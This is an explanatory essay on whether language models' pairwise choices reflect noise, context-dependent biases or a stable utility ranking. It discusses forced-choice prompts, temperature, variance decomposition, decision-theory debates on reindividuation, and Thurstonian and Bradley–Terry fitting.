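# Stable value rankings and context-dependent biases in language models

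## Preferences, outcomes and language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually pick one when asked to choose between two states of the world. When the question is repeated many times, they often favor the same one. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this tendency. It could be noise, a reaction to the wording of the question, or part of a ranking that covers many outcomes and holds across contexts.

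In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, a choice between a sum of money and a car. GPT-4o chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, regardless of which option was listed first. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders, so it chose whichever item was option A.

The answers at $10,000 and $1,000 look like parts of a ranking, while those at $3,000 look more like an effect of how the options were laid out. Any such lean could come from the way the question was asked or from a ranking that would also show up under other questions. A few answers about a car aren't enough to tell which, and it helps to know first how a model comes to print "A".

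### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It learns to do this in pre-training, when developers run it over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a forum argument in the style of the people who write them.

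Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. They show it examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which people, or other models in their place, compare answers and training makes the kind they rate higher more likely. Either the earlier training on web text or this later training could lead the model to favor some outcomes over others. The web text may express some preferences far more often than others, and raters may reward some opinions and penalize others.

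The prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model, including the question and any instructions or earlier conversation. The prompt and the model's weights determine the probabilities for the next token. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This drawing is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same prompt can get "A" on one run and "B" on the next.

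A setting called temperature controls how much the draw matters. The model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ, and the probability of that token at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 70% chance of answering "A" and a 30% chance of answering "B". At temperature 0.5 the chance of "A" rises to about 84%, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 60%. As the temperature approaches 0, the model answers "A" almost every time. Ten identical answers at a low temperature may therefore come from a fairly weak lean, while the share of "A" answers at temperature 1 directly estimates the model's underlying probability of answering "A".

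Studies of preferences differ in the temperature they use. Mazeika and colleagues mostly used temperature 1 and ran each prompt ten times. When they varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average values they inferred for the outcomes barely changed (correlations above 0.99). Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set the temperature to 0, where repeated runs of one prompt should give nearly identical results. Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This gives randomness more chances to affect the answer, since a different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different letter at the end.

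Repeating a prompt only measures the answer probabilities for that prompt. Changing the wording or the order of the options creates a new prompt, which may have different probabilities.

### Outcomes, preferences and utility functions

In this research, an outcome is a described state of the world that a model compares with another. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, each as a short sentence. Some are personal and mundane ("You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), and others concern everybody, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. It is unclear what receiving a kayak would mean for a program. Mazeika and colleagues also concede, in the NeurIPS version of their paper, that an outcome is news only relative to what the model already assumes. If a model assumes that cancer has already been cured, it may put a low value on the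 sentence "cancer has been cured" because of its beliefs about medicine, not its attitude to the sick.

A preference is a tendency to choose one outcome over another, and the term does not imply feeling or awareness. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define it as a disposition to choose, which lets them set aside the question of consciousness. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, cautions that a model may be answering in character, or following some procedure that has nothing to do with preference as people know it.

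In decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies choice, x ≻ y means that the chooser prefers outcome x to outcome y, and x ~ y means that the chooser is indifferent between them. The theory requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for every two outcomes, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.

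GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Transitivity then requires it to choose $10,000 over $1,000, and it would be very surprising if it didn't. If it chose the $1,000, its choices would form a preference cycle: $10,000 over the car, the car over $1,000, and $1,000 over $10,000. With no ties allowed, there are eight ways to answer the three questions. Six put the outcomes in order and two are cycles, so a chooser who flipped a fair coin for each question would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

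A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when x ≻ y. In the example, U($10,000) = 3, U(car) = 2 and U($1,000) = 1 fit the preferences. No utility function fits the cycle $10,000 ≻ car ≻ $1,000 ≻ $10,000, because U($10,000) would have to be greater than itself. For any finite list of outcomes, some utility function fits the preferences if they are complete and transitive, where transitivity also covers indifference (if x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ~ z). Mazeika and colleagues call such preferences coherent.

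Only the order of the numbers matters, so 900, 5 and −40 represent the three choices just as well as 3, 2 and 1. The distances between the numbers become meaningful once the chooser also compares gambles. A chooser has the expected utility property if its utility for a gamble equals the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If such a chooser prefers a ticket with an even chance of $10,000 or $1,000 to the car, then the car's utility is less than halfway up from that of $1,000 to that of $10,000. Utility in this sense is unrelated to utilitarianism, the moral doctrine that people should maximise total welfare, since a utility function can represent selfish preferences as easily as generous ones.

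Mazeika and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's repeated "A" in the choice between $3,000 and the car as indifference: a model that has no preference but must name a letter falls back on one letter. They point out that GPT-4o stops doing this when the sum rises to $10,000 or falls to $1,000, which is decent evidence that the money and the car affect its answers. It is weaker evidence that the model values $3,000 and the car equally. If it did, it should prefer $3,100 to the car, assuming that it prefers more money to less. If it still has no preference at $3,100, its preferences may fail to rank the two outcomes, which would violate completeness, or it may not be sensitive enough to register a difference of $100. One pair of answers in each order can't distinguish these possibilities from each other or from a true tie.

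### The forced-choice question

Most of the evidence comes from forced-choice questions, which offer two options and accept only one of them as an answer. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* introduces two observations about the state of the world and contains the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It then lists the two outcomes as "Option A" and "Option B" and ends with the instruction 'Please respond with only "A" or "B".' The researchers give the model every selected pair in both orders and add up the answers.

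The format is practical because a program can tally letters more easily than essays. When assistants can answer freely, they tend to discuss both sides of a delicate comparison or decline to make it. Easy tallying matters because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, and even a well-chosen sample of them runs to thousands.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) objects that forced choice reduces preference strength, indifference and uncertainty to a single answer. When the study allowed neutral answers to questions set in concrete scenarios, many models consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference". A model that answers "A" might therefore have declined to choose if the prompt had allowed it. A full table of answers also doesn't prove that the model's preferences are complete, because forced choice produces an answer for every pair whether or not a preference exists. As a proxy for completeness,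 Mazeika and colleagues use how decisive a model's answers are and how well they agree across versions of the same comparison.

*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models favoured particular option labels regardless of the options' content. Researchers can record a model's answer by reading its written reply or by checking which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. The paper reports that these two methods frequently disagree, and more so for models that are poor at following instructions.

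One remedy is to vary the form of the question. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, a study on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, puts the same choice between two actions in three forms. The model has to answer "A" or "B" in the first, repeat the chosen action word for word in the second, and say yes or no in the third to whether it would prefer one action over the other. Each form is used with the actions in both orders, which makes six templates. A model with a real preference should express it in all six.

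### Stated and revealed preferences

All of these questions ask a model what it prefers. Economists call such answers stated preferences and contrast them with revealed preferences, which they infer from behavior. A shopper who says they love vegetables but fills the trolley with crisps has stated one preference and revealed another. Mazeika and colleagues say that their primary method elicits stated preferences.

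The boundary between stated and revealed preferences is harder to draw for language models, because nearly everything a model does is produce text. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts the principles a model endorses in response to abstract prompts as stated preferences, and the pattern of its decisions in detailed scenarios as revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues consider this definition of revealed preferences too broad, because the scenarios are hypothetical and nothing happens as a result of the model's answers. For example, a prompt may put the model in charge of a runaway trolley and ask whether to divert it so that it kills one person instead of five.

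In the researchers' own experiments, each of 20 models names one of two tasks on the first line of its reply and then has to carry it out. In one experiment, the options are a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing a list. In another, they are two questions to answer, mostly taken from Quora, and in a third, they are two pieces of professional work. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, but the models were not told this before they chose.

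Giving a model the task it picks brings the test closer to actual behavior than recording only an "A" or "B". The method is based on experiments in which people receive what they pick and so have a reason to pick honestly. Whether that reasoning applies to models is debatable, since it assumes that doing one task rather than another makes some difference to the model. The method also works only for outcomes a researcher can bring about. A researcher can give a model a list to sort but can't reduce world poverty because the model chose that option, so stated preferences are often the only evidence about the largest outcomes, which are also the ones that worry people most.

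### How the dispute arose

Researchers had documented political and moral leanings in many language models long before anyone fitted utility functions to the models' answers. Many thought the models were reproducing biases in their training text. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter issue for readers without a technical background, describes the common view that models are capable but passive tools with no goals or values of their own.

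*Utility Engineering*, published by the same organisation in February 2025, challenged that view. It claimed that utility functions fit the choices of large models well, and fit them better as models grow more capable, so that one could speak of a value system behind the answers. If a model's biases come from one ranking, a researcher should be able to use a few answers to predict how it will answer many new questions, whereas if the biases are unrelated, knowing how it chose between $10,000 and a car would be little help in predicting its other choices. A ranking might also be harder to correct than a collection of separate biases.

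There is much less dispute about where the leans come from. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that different large models have similar utilities because of their pre-training data. Even if a lean came from the training data, it may still be part of a ranking rather than isolated or shallow.

Critics have focused on whether the structure is really there. Ajayi and colleagues mention a rival view that a language model is a superposition of a vast number of possible characters, with no single stable identity underneath. They also repeat philosophers' old complaint that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices after the fact. In their view, a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when A improves in the respect that made it attractive. They report that even the most capable models they tested often fail to do so.

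## Noise, context-dependent bias and stable ranking

Researchers must agree on what counts as structure before they can settle whether there is any behind a model's answers. Let p(c) be the probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y in context c. The context is everything in the prompt except the two outcomes: the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, the language, and any preceding text.

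- The choice is *noise* if p(c) is close to one half in every context.
- It is a *context-dependent bias* if p(c) moves with features of c that are irrelevant to the comparison between x and y.
- It is a *stable preference* if p(c) is far from one half and nearly constant across contexts.

A stable *ranking* needs stable preferences over many outcomes, and those preferences have to fit together into one order.

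Answers contain some sampling noise whenever p(c) is strictly between 0 and 1, so even a model with a stable preference will sometimes give the other answer. The definitions also don't set an exact boundary between a stable preference and noise. A model that picks x 60% of the time in every context could be described as having a weak stable preference or as choosing mostly at random with a slight bias toward x, depending on the threshold used.

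### Four models

Suppose researchers ask four models to choose between x and y many times. Model A picks x 55% of the time in every context. Model B picks x 95% of the time when x is listed first and 5% of the time when x is listed second. Model C picks x 90% of the time in English and 15% in French. Model D picks x 85% of the time in English and 90% in French.

If the researchers use both contexts equally often and pool the answers, they get 55% for A, 50% for B and 52.5% for C. All three seem to choose almost at random, but only A does, because B's answers depend on the layout of the prompt and C's on its language.

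Splitting the variance of the answers brings the difference out. Count each choice of x as 1 and each choice of y as 0. Within a single context the variance is p(c)(1 − p(c)), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. Write p̄ for the average of p(c) over the contexts. The variance of the pooled answers then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p(c)(1 − p(c)) + variance of p(c).

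(The mean on the right equals p̄ minus the mean of p(c)², and the variance equals the mean of p(c)² minus p̄², so the mean of p(c)² cancels when they are added.) The part within contexts comes from repeating the same prompt, and the part between contexts comes from changing it.

| Model | Chance of choosing x | Average | Variance within contexts | Variance between contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
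| A | 55% always | 55% | 0.2475 | 0 |
| B | 95% if x is first, 5% if second | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.2025 |
| C | 90% in English, 15% in French | 52.5% | 0.1088 | 0.1406 |
| D | 85% in English, 90% in French | 87.5% | 0.1088 | 0.0006 |

Differences between contexts account for about four fifths of the variance in model B's answers, a little over half of the variance in C's, and none or almost none in A's and D's. A and D have different averages, so a researcher needs both the average and the between-context variance to classify a model.

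C and D have the same variance within contexts, because a 15% chance of x is as unpredictable as an 85% chance. Someone who only repeated each prompt and counted how often the answer changed would rate the two models equally consistent.

### Where the measurement can go wrong

The between-context variance depends on which contexts the researchers test. If they had tested Model C only in English, they would have found a steady 90% and mistaken it for a stable preference somewhat stronger than Model D's. If nine tenths of their prompts had been in English, Model C's between-context variance would have been about 0.05 instead of 0.14. A claim of stability therefore covers only the contexts tested, and perhaps others like them.

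The variance also doesn't show whether the model's preference reverses between contexts. A model that picks x 95% of the time in one context and 55% in another has a between-context variance of 0.04, and so does a model that picks x 70% and 30% of the time. The first model favors x in both contexts, while the second favors it in only one. If the question is which outcome a model ranks higher, a reversal matters much more than a shift that leaves x ahead.

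Ten answers are too few to distinguish Model A from a perfectly even chooser, because a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten flips about 38% of the time. The gap between 55% and 50% reaches two standard errors at around 400 answers. Sampling noise also makes p(c) look less constant than it is. With ten answers per context, Model D's measured between-context variance would average about 0.006, nearly ten times the true value. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from chance alone.

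A temperature of 0 can completely hide the difference between noise and preference. If the answer is a single letter, Model A's 55% becomes 100% in every context, and A becomes indistinguishable from D. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), a study of whether language models share the values of particular cultures, used temperature 0 for most experiments. This was reasonable because the study aimed to find answers that change with the format of the question, and Model C would still switch from x to y between English and French at temperature 0.

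A researcher also has to decide how much variation "nearly constant" allows. Khan and colleagues based their threshold on the standard deviation between countries in human answers to the same survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If reversing the order of the answer options shifts a model's answers by more than that, a researcher can't safely attribute a difference of that size to culture. Questions about kayaks or asteroids have no obvious human spread to use, so a researcher would have to justify some other threshold.

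### From stable preferences to a ranking

A model could choose x over y, y over z and z over x, each 90% of the time in every context tested. Each preference is stable, but together they form a cycle, so there is no coherent ranking. Checking the stability of each pair across contexts would not reveal this incoherence, which appears only when the pairs are considered together.

A model can also be coherent without being stable. Imagine a model that ranks three outcomes x, y, z in English, y, z, x in French and z, x, y in Arabic. Its choices are coherent within each language. But if researchers pool the three languages, they will find that it chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two thirds of the time. The pooled preferences form a cycle that doesn't appear in any single language. Voting theorists know this as Condorcet's paradox, with voters in place of languages.

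Pooling can also make a model look more orderly than it is. If Model B follows its habit on every pair of outcomes, averaging over both orders gives a tie on every pair. These ties form a complete and transitive ranking, and a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome fits them perfectly. Model B would do very badly on the decisiveness measure that Mazeika and colleagues use, but it would pass a test that only checked the averages for cycles.

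A ranking can be stable even if choices between some pairs are noisy. When a chooser values two outcomes about equally, p(c) should be close to one half, and many neighbors in a list of 500 outcomes will be nearly tied. Noise is evidence against a stable ranking when it occurs between outcomes that should be far apart in value, such as a kayak and the end of poverty.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Whether a bias depends on context is a separate question from whether it is unfair. Suppose a model counts a life in one country as worth half a life in another, in every language and under every wording. Most people would call that a bad bias, but it is also a stable preference, and it is part of a ranking if it fits with the model's other choices. Model B's tendency to pick the first option is context-dependent. It does no harm when the options are two equally good restaurants. It could do a lot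 of harm when they are two job applicants, although it wouldn't consistently favor any group unless one group tended to come first.

Writers on both sides of the dispute use "bias" to mean a constant leaning. Mazeika and colleagues describe the unequal values they infer for human lives as "deeply ingrained biases" and, in the same passage, as part of the models' value systems. Elsewhere they argue that utilities have "far more structure than simple biases". These statements are compatible if "bias" means an unfair weighting in the first and an isolated quirk in the second. Khan and colleagues, who doubt that the values are stable, warn against reading survey answers as evidence of "inherent biases", meaning lasting properties of the model rather than artifacts of how the researchers asked.

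In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its average and the true value. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, and one whose readings scatter evenly around the right weight is unbiased, however wide the scatter. A context-dependent bias is almost the reverse, because it means that a model's answer changes with context when it shouldn't. The statistical sense also requires a true value for comparison. For a scale, this is the actual weight, but it is not clear what the true value of "x is better than y" would be for a language model, unless one brings in a moral standard or the model's own considered answer.

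### Which features are irrelevant?

The definition of context-dependent bias depends heavily on what counts as "irrelevant", which is sometimes easy to judge. Model B picks the first option 95% of the time, whatever the outcomes. This habit is very stable, but it is about position, and an option such as a kayak is no better for being listed first. Swapping the options reveals the habit. Real models can have such a habit alongside preferences, as GPT-4o did in its answers about the car. Claude 3.5 Sonnet similarly falls back on "B" when it shows no clear lean. A model might therefore have a context-dependent bias on some pairs and a stable ranking of the rest.

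In other cases p(c) should change. Suppose a model chooses a car over $3,000 nine times out of ten, and the researchers then add that the recipient is blind and lives alone. If the model switches to the money, its choices are less consistent but no less sensible, because the new fact changes what the car is worth to the recipient.

Context can also matter because it carries information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner prefers chicken to steak until he notices frog's legs on the menu, and then orders the steak. He doesn't want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a good steak. The language of a prompt may also carry information. If the outcome is a free subscription to a French newspaper, a question in French is some evidence that the person asking can read it. For the outcome "global poverty falls by 10%", it is much harder to justify changing one's answer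 because of the prompt's language.

One repair is to write the relevant facts into the outcomes. "A car for a blind person who lives alone" is then a different outcome from "a car", and the switch no longer counts as a change of preference. Philosophers call this reindividuation, because it changes which outcomes count as the same. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) illustrates it with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a dinner guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one is left. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely chooses the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle. The cycle disappears once the description includes manners, because taking the big apple and leaving a friend the small one is then a different outcome from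 taking the big apple and leaving an orange.

The trouble is that the repair works too well. The philosopher John Broome made this point in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with a character called Maurice, whose case Mamou sets out. Maurice would rather stay home than go to Rome, rather go to Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay home. He explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains makes him look cultured. So there are really two ways of staying home:

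home (when the alternative was Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (when the alternative was mountaineering).

The cycle is now an ordinary ranking of four outcomes. Broome asked how far this splitting of outcomes could go. If any difference between two situations may split an outcome, then every pattern of choice is transitive under some description, so transitivity doesn't rule out any of them. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses the same problem.

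The same move would turn any context-dependent bias into a stable preference. One could describe Model C as ranking "x, requested in English" above y and y above "x, requested in French", and even Model B as having a stable preference for whichever option comes first. The answers alone don't rule out these descriptions.

Broome offered two rules to stop the splitting. Under the first, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under the second, outcomes may differ in any way, but a chooser must be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. If fear of looking like a coward is a bad reason, Maurice is irrational under both rules. The first rule makes his two ways of staying home a single outcome, so his preferences are cyclic again. The second allows them to be different outcomes, but he prefers one when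 he should be indifferent. Both rules require a judgment about which reasons are good, and that judgment can't be made from consistency alone. Broome used this point to argue against the view, inspired by David Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with one another.

The philosopher James Dreier wanted a test that depended less on outside judgment. As Mamou describes it, the test is to ask Maurice whether he himself cares about the difference, that is, whether he would rank staying home when Rome was the alternative above mountaineering. He can never face that choice, but if he says yes, his four-way ranking is consistent and the cycle was only apparent. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

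Mamou objects with a variant of Maurice called Mauricette. She makes the same three choices, but for her the special pairing is Rome and home, because being in Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She would fail Dreier's question about home and mountaineering, although her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. One could ask about every possible pairing, but that would put a very heavy burden on the chooser. Language models add a further problem, because a model's answer about what matters to it is also generated text and may vary with the prompt.

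Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argued that judging whether a set of choices is consistent requires referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Two sentences can contradict each other, but taking an orange today doesn't contradict taking an apple tomorrow unless we assume something about what the chooser was trying to do.

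Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, respond by building the norm into the theory and judging choices given that norm. For the dinner guest, the norm might be "never take the larger of two apples". When the norm permits more than one option, the guest follows a transitive ranking of big apple, then orange, then small apple. Consistency remains testable, but only if the norm is specified in advance. If observers could invent norms after seeing the choices, they could make any choices look consistent, which is the problem Broome raised.

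The same lesson seems to apply to tests on language models. Researchers have to say which features are irrelevant, and others can challenge their judgment. Mazeika and colleagues treat five kinds of change as superficial: translation into other languages, altered spelling and punctuation, rephrasing of the question, different option labels, and pages of unrelated software engineering text before the question. Few people would object to calling punctuation superficial, but whether translation is superficial depends on the outcomes, as the French newspaper example suggests.

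Khan and colleagues present a harder case. They had models compare job application letters while playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The letters in each pair leaned towards opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism versus collectivism. The researchers chose these roles because they thought none should affect judgments of a letter's quality, but the role made a significant difference on three of the six dimensions. One could object that an applicant and a manager want different things from a letter, which would make the shift a response to relevant context. This objection has some merit, though it would not apply to a shift caused by swapping the order of the letters.

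Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers preregister their experiments by publishing their plans before collecting data. If the plan lists the irrelevant features, nobody can reclassify a feature after learning that it affects the model's choices. Critics then can't relabel a reasonable response as a bias, and defenders can't explain away a bias by counting one outcome as two different ones.

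### Preferences that the question helps to create

The argument so far assumes that a preference exists and that context may distort it. Psychologists have long doubted this assumption about people. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave people pairs of gambles with roughly equal expected value, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. For example, a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, with a loss of $1 otherwise, is worth about $3.86 on average. An 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, with a loss of $1.50 otherwise, is worth about $3.85.

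People choosing between two gambles often took the safer one, but many of the same people put a higher price on the long shot when they had to price each gamble. This is a preference reversal. In the notation above, p(c) crosses one half when the context changes from choosing to pricing. Under standard theory, both procedures should produce the same order, because people should put a higher price on the gamble they prefer.

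The usual explanation is that the two tasks draw attention to different features. People who name a price start from the dollar amount of the prize and adjust it downwards too little, while people who choose give more weight to the chance of winning. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to describe such preferences as constructed, meaning that people often work out what they prefer when asked, and the way they are asked affects the answer. On this account, it may be a mistake to ask which of the two orders is the person's real one.

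Khan and colleagues similarly describe language models' answers as largely "constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms". Mazeika and colleagues also observe that human and machine judgments vary with framing, but they respond by recording probabilities and averaging over the order of the options. Averaging removes some of the distortion if there is a fixed preference underneath, but if each format produces its own preference, the average depends on the mix of formats the researchers happened to include.

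The comparison with people also gives some support to the view that rankings are stable. Preference reversals occur most readily when the options are unfamiliar and close in value. People almost never reverse their preference for winning $10 over winning $5. An answer constructed on the spot can also be stable. A person who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has to work it out, but gets 408 however the question is phrased. If a model's answer changes with the format, this is direct evidence against a stable preference on that comparison. If the answer stays the same, the model may have retrieved a stored value or worked out the same result each time, and its choices alone can't distinguish the two.

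## How a ranking is inferred from repeated choices

To infer how a model ranks 500 outcomes, researchers ask it to choose between many pairs of them, count its answers, and look for one set of utilities that would make those counts likely. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a method of this kind in 1927, and similar methods now produce chess ratings and chatbot leaderboards.

### From answers to probabilities

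Researchers start with a list of outcomes or other items, and the ranking covers only that list. Mazeika and colleagues used their 500 sentences about the state of the world. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used four lists of 50 items. They asked models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more inhabitants, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, so researchers can check those inferred rankings against the facts.

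Next, the researchers ask about each selected pair in both orders and repeat every prompt several times. Chawla and colleagues also varied the wording in four ways and labeled the options with random letters, so that a habit of picking one letter wouldn't consistently favor the same item. They discarded answers that named neither option. If a model refuses mostly on certain pairs, the remaining answers may poorly reflect how it treats those pairs.

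The next step converts the counts into probabilities. Suppose a model picks x in nine of ten runs when x comes first and in six of ten when x comes second. That is 15 of 20 runs, so the estimated probability is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.1. This average doesn't show that the model picked x three fewer times in ten when the options were swapped. A model that answers "A" every time gets exactly 0.5, which the later steps treat as a tie.

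Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted to these averages predicted unseen choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They take this as strong evidence that a model that always answers "A" is indifferent between the two outcomes, but averaging would also help if the model couldn't compare them.

### From probabilities to utilities

A Thurstonian model assumes that an outcome's utility varies a little from one comparison to the next. Each time outcome x comes up, its utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μx and variance σx², and the outcome with the higher draw wins. If the draws for x and y are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The probability that x wins is therefore

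P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Suppose three outcomes x, y and z have means 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The two variances in each comparison add up to 1, so the denominator is 1. The gap between x and y is 0.6, so x beats y with probability Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. The gap between y and z is also 0.6, so y beats z with the same probability. The gap between x and z is 1.2, so x beats z with probability Φ(1.2), or about 0.88.

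In practice researchers work backwards, from the choices to the means and variances. If the model chose x over y in k of n answers, and the candidate utilities predict a probability p, that pair contributes

k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

to the log-likelihood. A program adjusts the means and variances until the sum over all pairs is as large as possible. For 500 outcomes that means 500 means and 500 variances. Adding 10 to every mean leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. The zero point and the unit of the scale are therefore arbitrary.

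The distances on this scale come entirely from inconsistency in the model's choices. If a model always chose x over y, y over z and x over z, the fit would keep improving as the gaps grew, because Φ approaches 1 but never reaches it. The data would then determine only the order. This can easily happen at temperature 0, the setting that Ajayi and colleagues used. Researchers can keep the gaps finite with a penalty on extreme values, or choose outcomes that make a penalty unnecessary. For the jokes and the runaway car, Chawla and colleagues kept only items that people's choices connected in both directions, so that each item beat every other directly or through a chain of wins.

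The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each outcome a single score θ and no variance of its own:

P(x over y) = exp(θx)/(exp(θx) + exp(θy)).

Makhijani and Ugander (2018) explain in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that both models add random noise to a fixed quality. Thurstone's noise is normal, while Bradley and Terry's follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along a chain. In the example, x beats y and y beats z at odds of about 2.65 to 1 each, so x should beat z at about 7 to 1, a probability of 0.875. Thurstone's model gives 0.885. Telling these probabilities apart would take more than 4,000 answers about x and z, so the choice between normal and Gumbel noise rarely matters much, and it matters less than whether each outcome may have its own variance.

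Bradley–Terry is also easier to fit. Its log-likelihood is concave, so an algorithm that keeps increasing it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model capable of producing preference cycles has this property. Researchers who pick a model because it is easy to fit may therefore have ruled out cycles before looking at the data.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

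Fifty items make only 1,225 pairs, and Chawla and colleagues asked about all of them. With 500 outcomes, a full survey at 20 answers per pair would take about 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead let the answers collected so far decide what to ask next:

1. They pair each outcome with the same number of randomly chosen partners, ask about those pairs, and fit a first set of utilities.
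2. Among the pairs not yet asked about, they look for those whose estimated means are close together and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
3. They ask about a batch of these, relaxing the two requirements or adding random pairs if too few qualify.
4. They fit the utilities again and return to step 2.

Choosing new pairs based on earlier fits saves queries because predictable answers add little information. If the first fit puts a 10% fall in global poverty far above a kayak, another question about the two will barely change the estimates, whereas a question about two outcomes with similar means can show which is higher. Without noise or cycles in the answers, a standard sorting method could put 500 items in order with fewer than 4,000 comparisons, about 3% of the pairs. Noise raises that number, but well-chosen pairs still save queries. Mazeika and colleagues report that this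 procedure is more accurate than random pairs for the same number of queries.

Skipping the comparison of x with z is safe only if preferences are transitive, so that the choices between x and y and between y and z predict the result. A model that ranked neighboring outcomes sensibly but made strange choices between distant ones could look more orderly than it is, although the random pairs at the start offer some protection. An optional last step adds artificial answers for unasked pairs whose result the fitted utilities predict with high confidence, then fits the utilities again. Those answers follow from the ranking already inferred, so they can't count as evidence for it.

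### Testing the fit on unseen pairs

A set of utilities can always be found that fits some choices better than others, so researchers test the utilities by prediction. They set some pairs aside, fit the utilities to the rest, and compare the predictions with the model's choices on the held-out pairs. Chawla and colleagues divide the pairs at random into five groups and hold out each group in turn, fitting to the other four.

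Researchers need to hold out whole pairs, because if they held out only two of the 20 answers about x and y, the other 18 would predict them well even if the model had no ranking. Recording a separate probability for every pair would match the observed choices perfectly but, as Makhijani and Ugander point out, would offer no basis for predicting a pair that nobody has asked about. A ranking offers that basis because it places x and z on the same scale even if the model has never been asked to choose between them.

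How predictions are scored also affects what the test can detect. Mazeika and colleagues reduce each predicted and observed probability to a winner and report how often the winners agree. A prediction that the model will choose x 95% of the time counts as correct if it chose x 55% of the time, while a prediction of 52% counts as wrong if it chose x 48% of the time. Chawla and colleagues use the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, which penalizes the first prediction heavily and the second very little.

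Accuracy also depends on which pairs the researchers hold out. Pairs drawn at random from a varied list often contain options with very different utilities, so the choices are easy to predict. The adaptive procedure favors pairs with similar utilities, where predictions would often be wrong even if the utilities were correct. Two accuracy figures are therefore hard to compare unless the held-out pairs were selected in the same way.

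### Stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity applies to definite preferences, so it must be adapted to data that are probabilities. Here p(x,y) is the probability of choosing x over y, and each form of stochastic transitivity applies when p(x,y) and p(y,z) are both at least one half. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires p(x,z) to be at least one half too. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires p(x,z) to be at least as large as the smaller of p(x,y) and p(y,z), and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as large as the larger. As *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes, the strong form implies the moderate form, which implies the weak form.

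If every outcome has the same variance, the strong form must hold. The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger gap always means a higher probability. In the example above, 0.88 exceeds 0.73.

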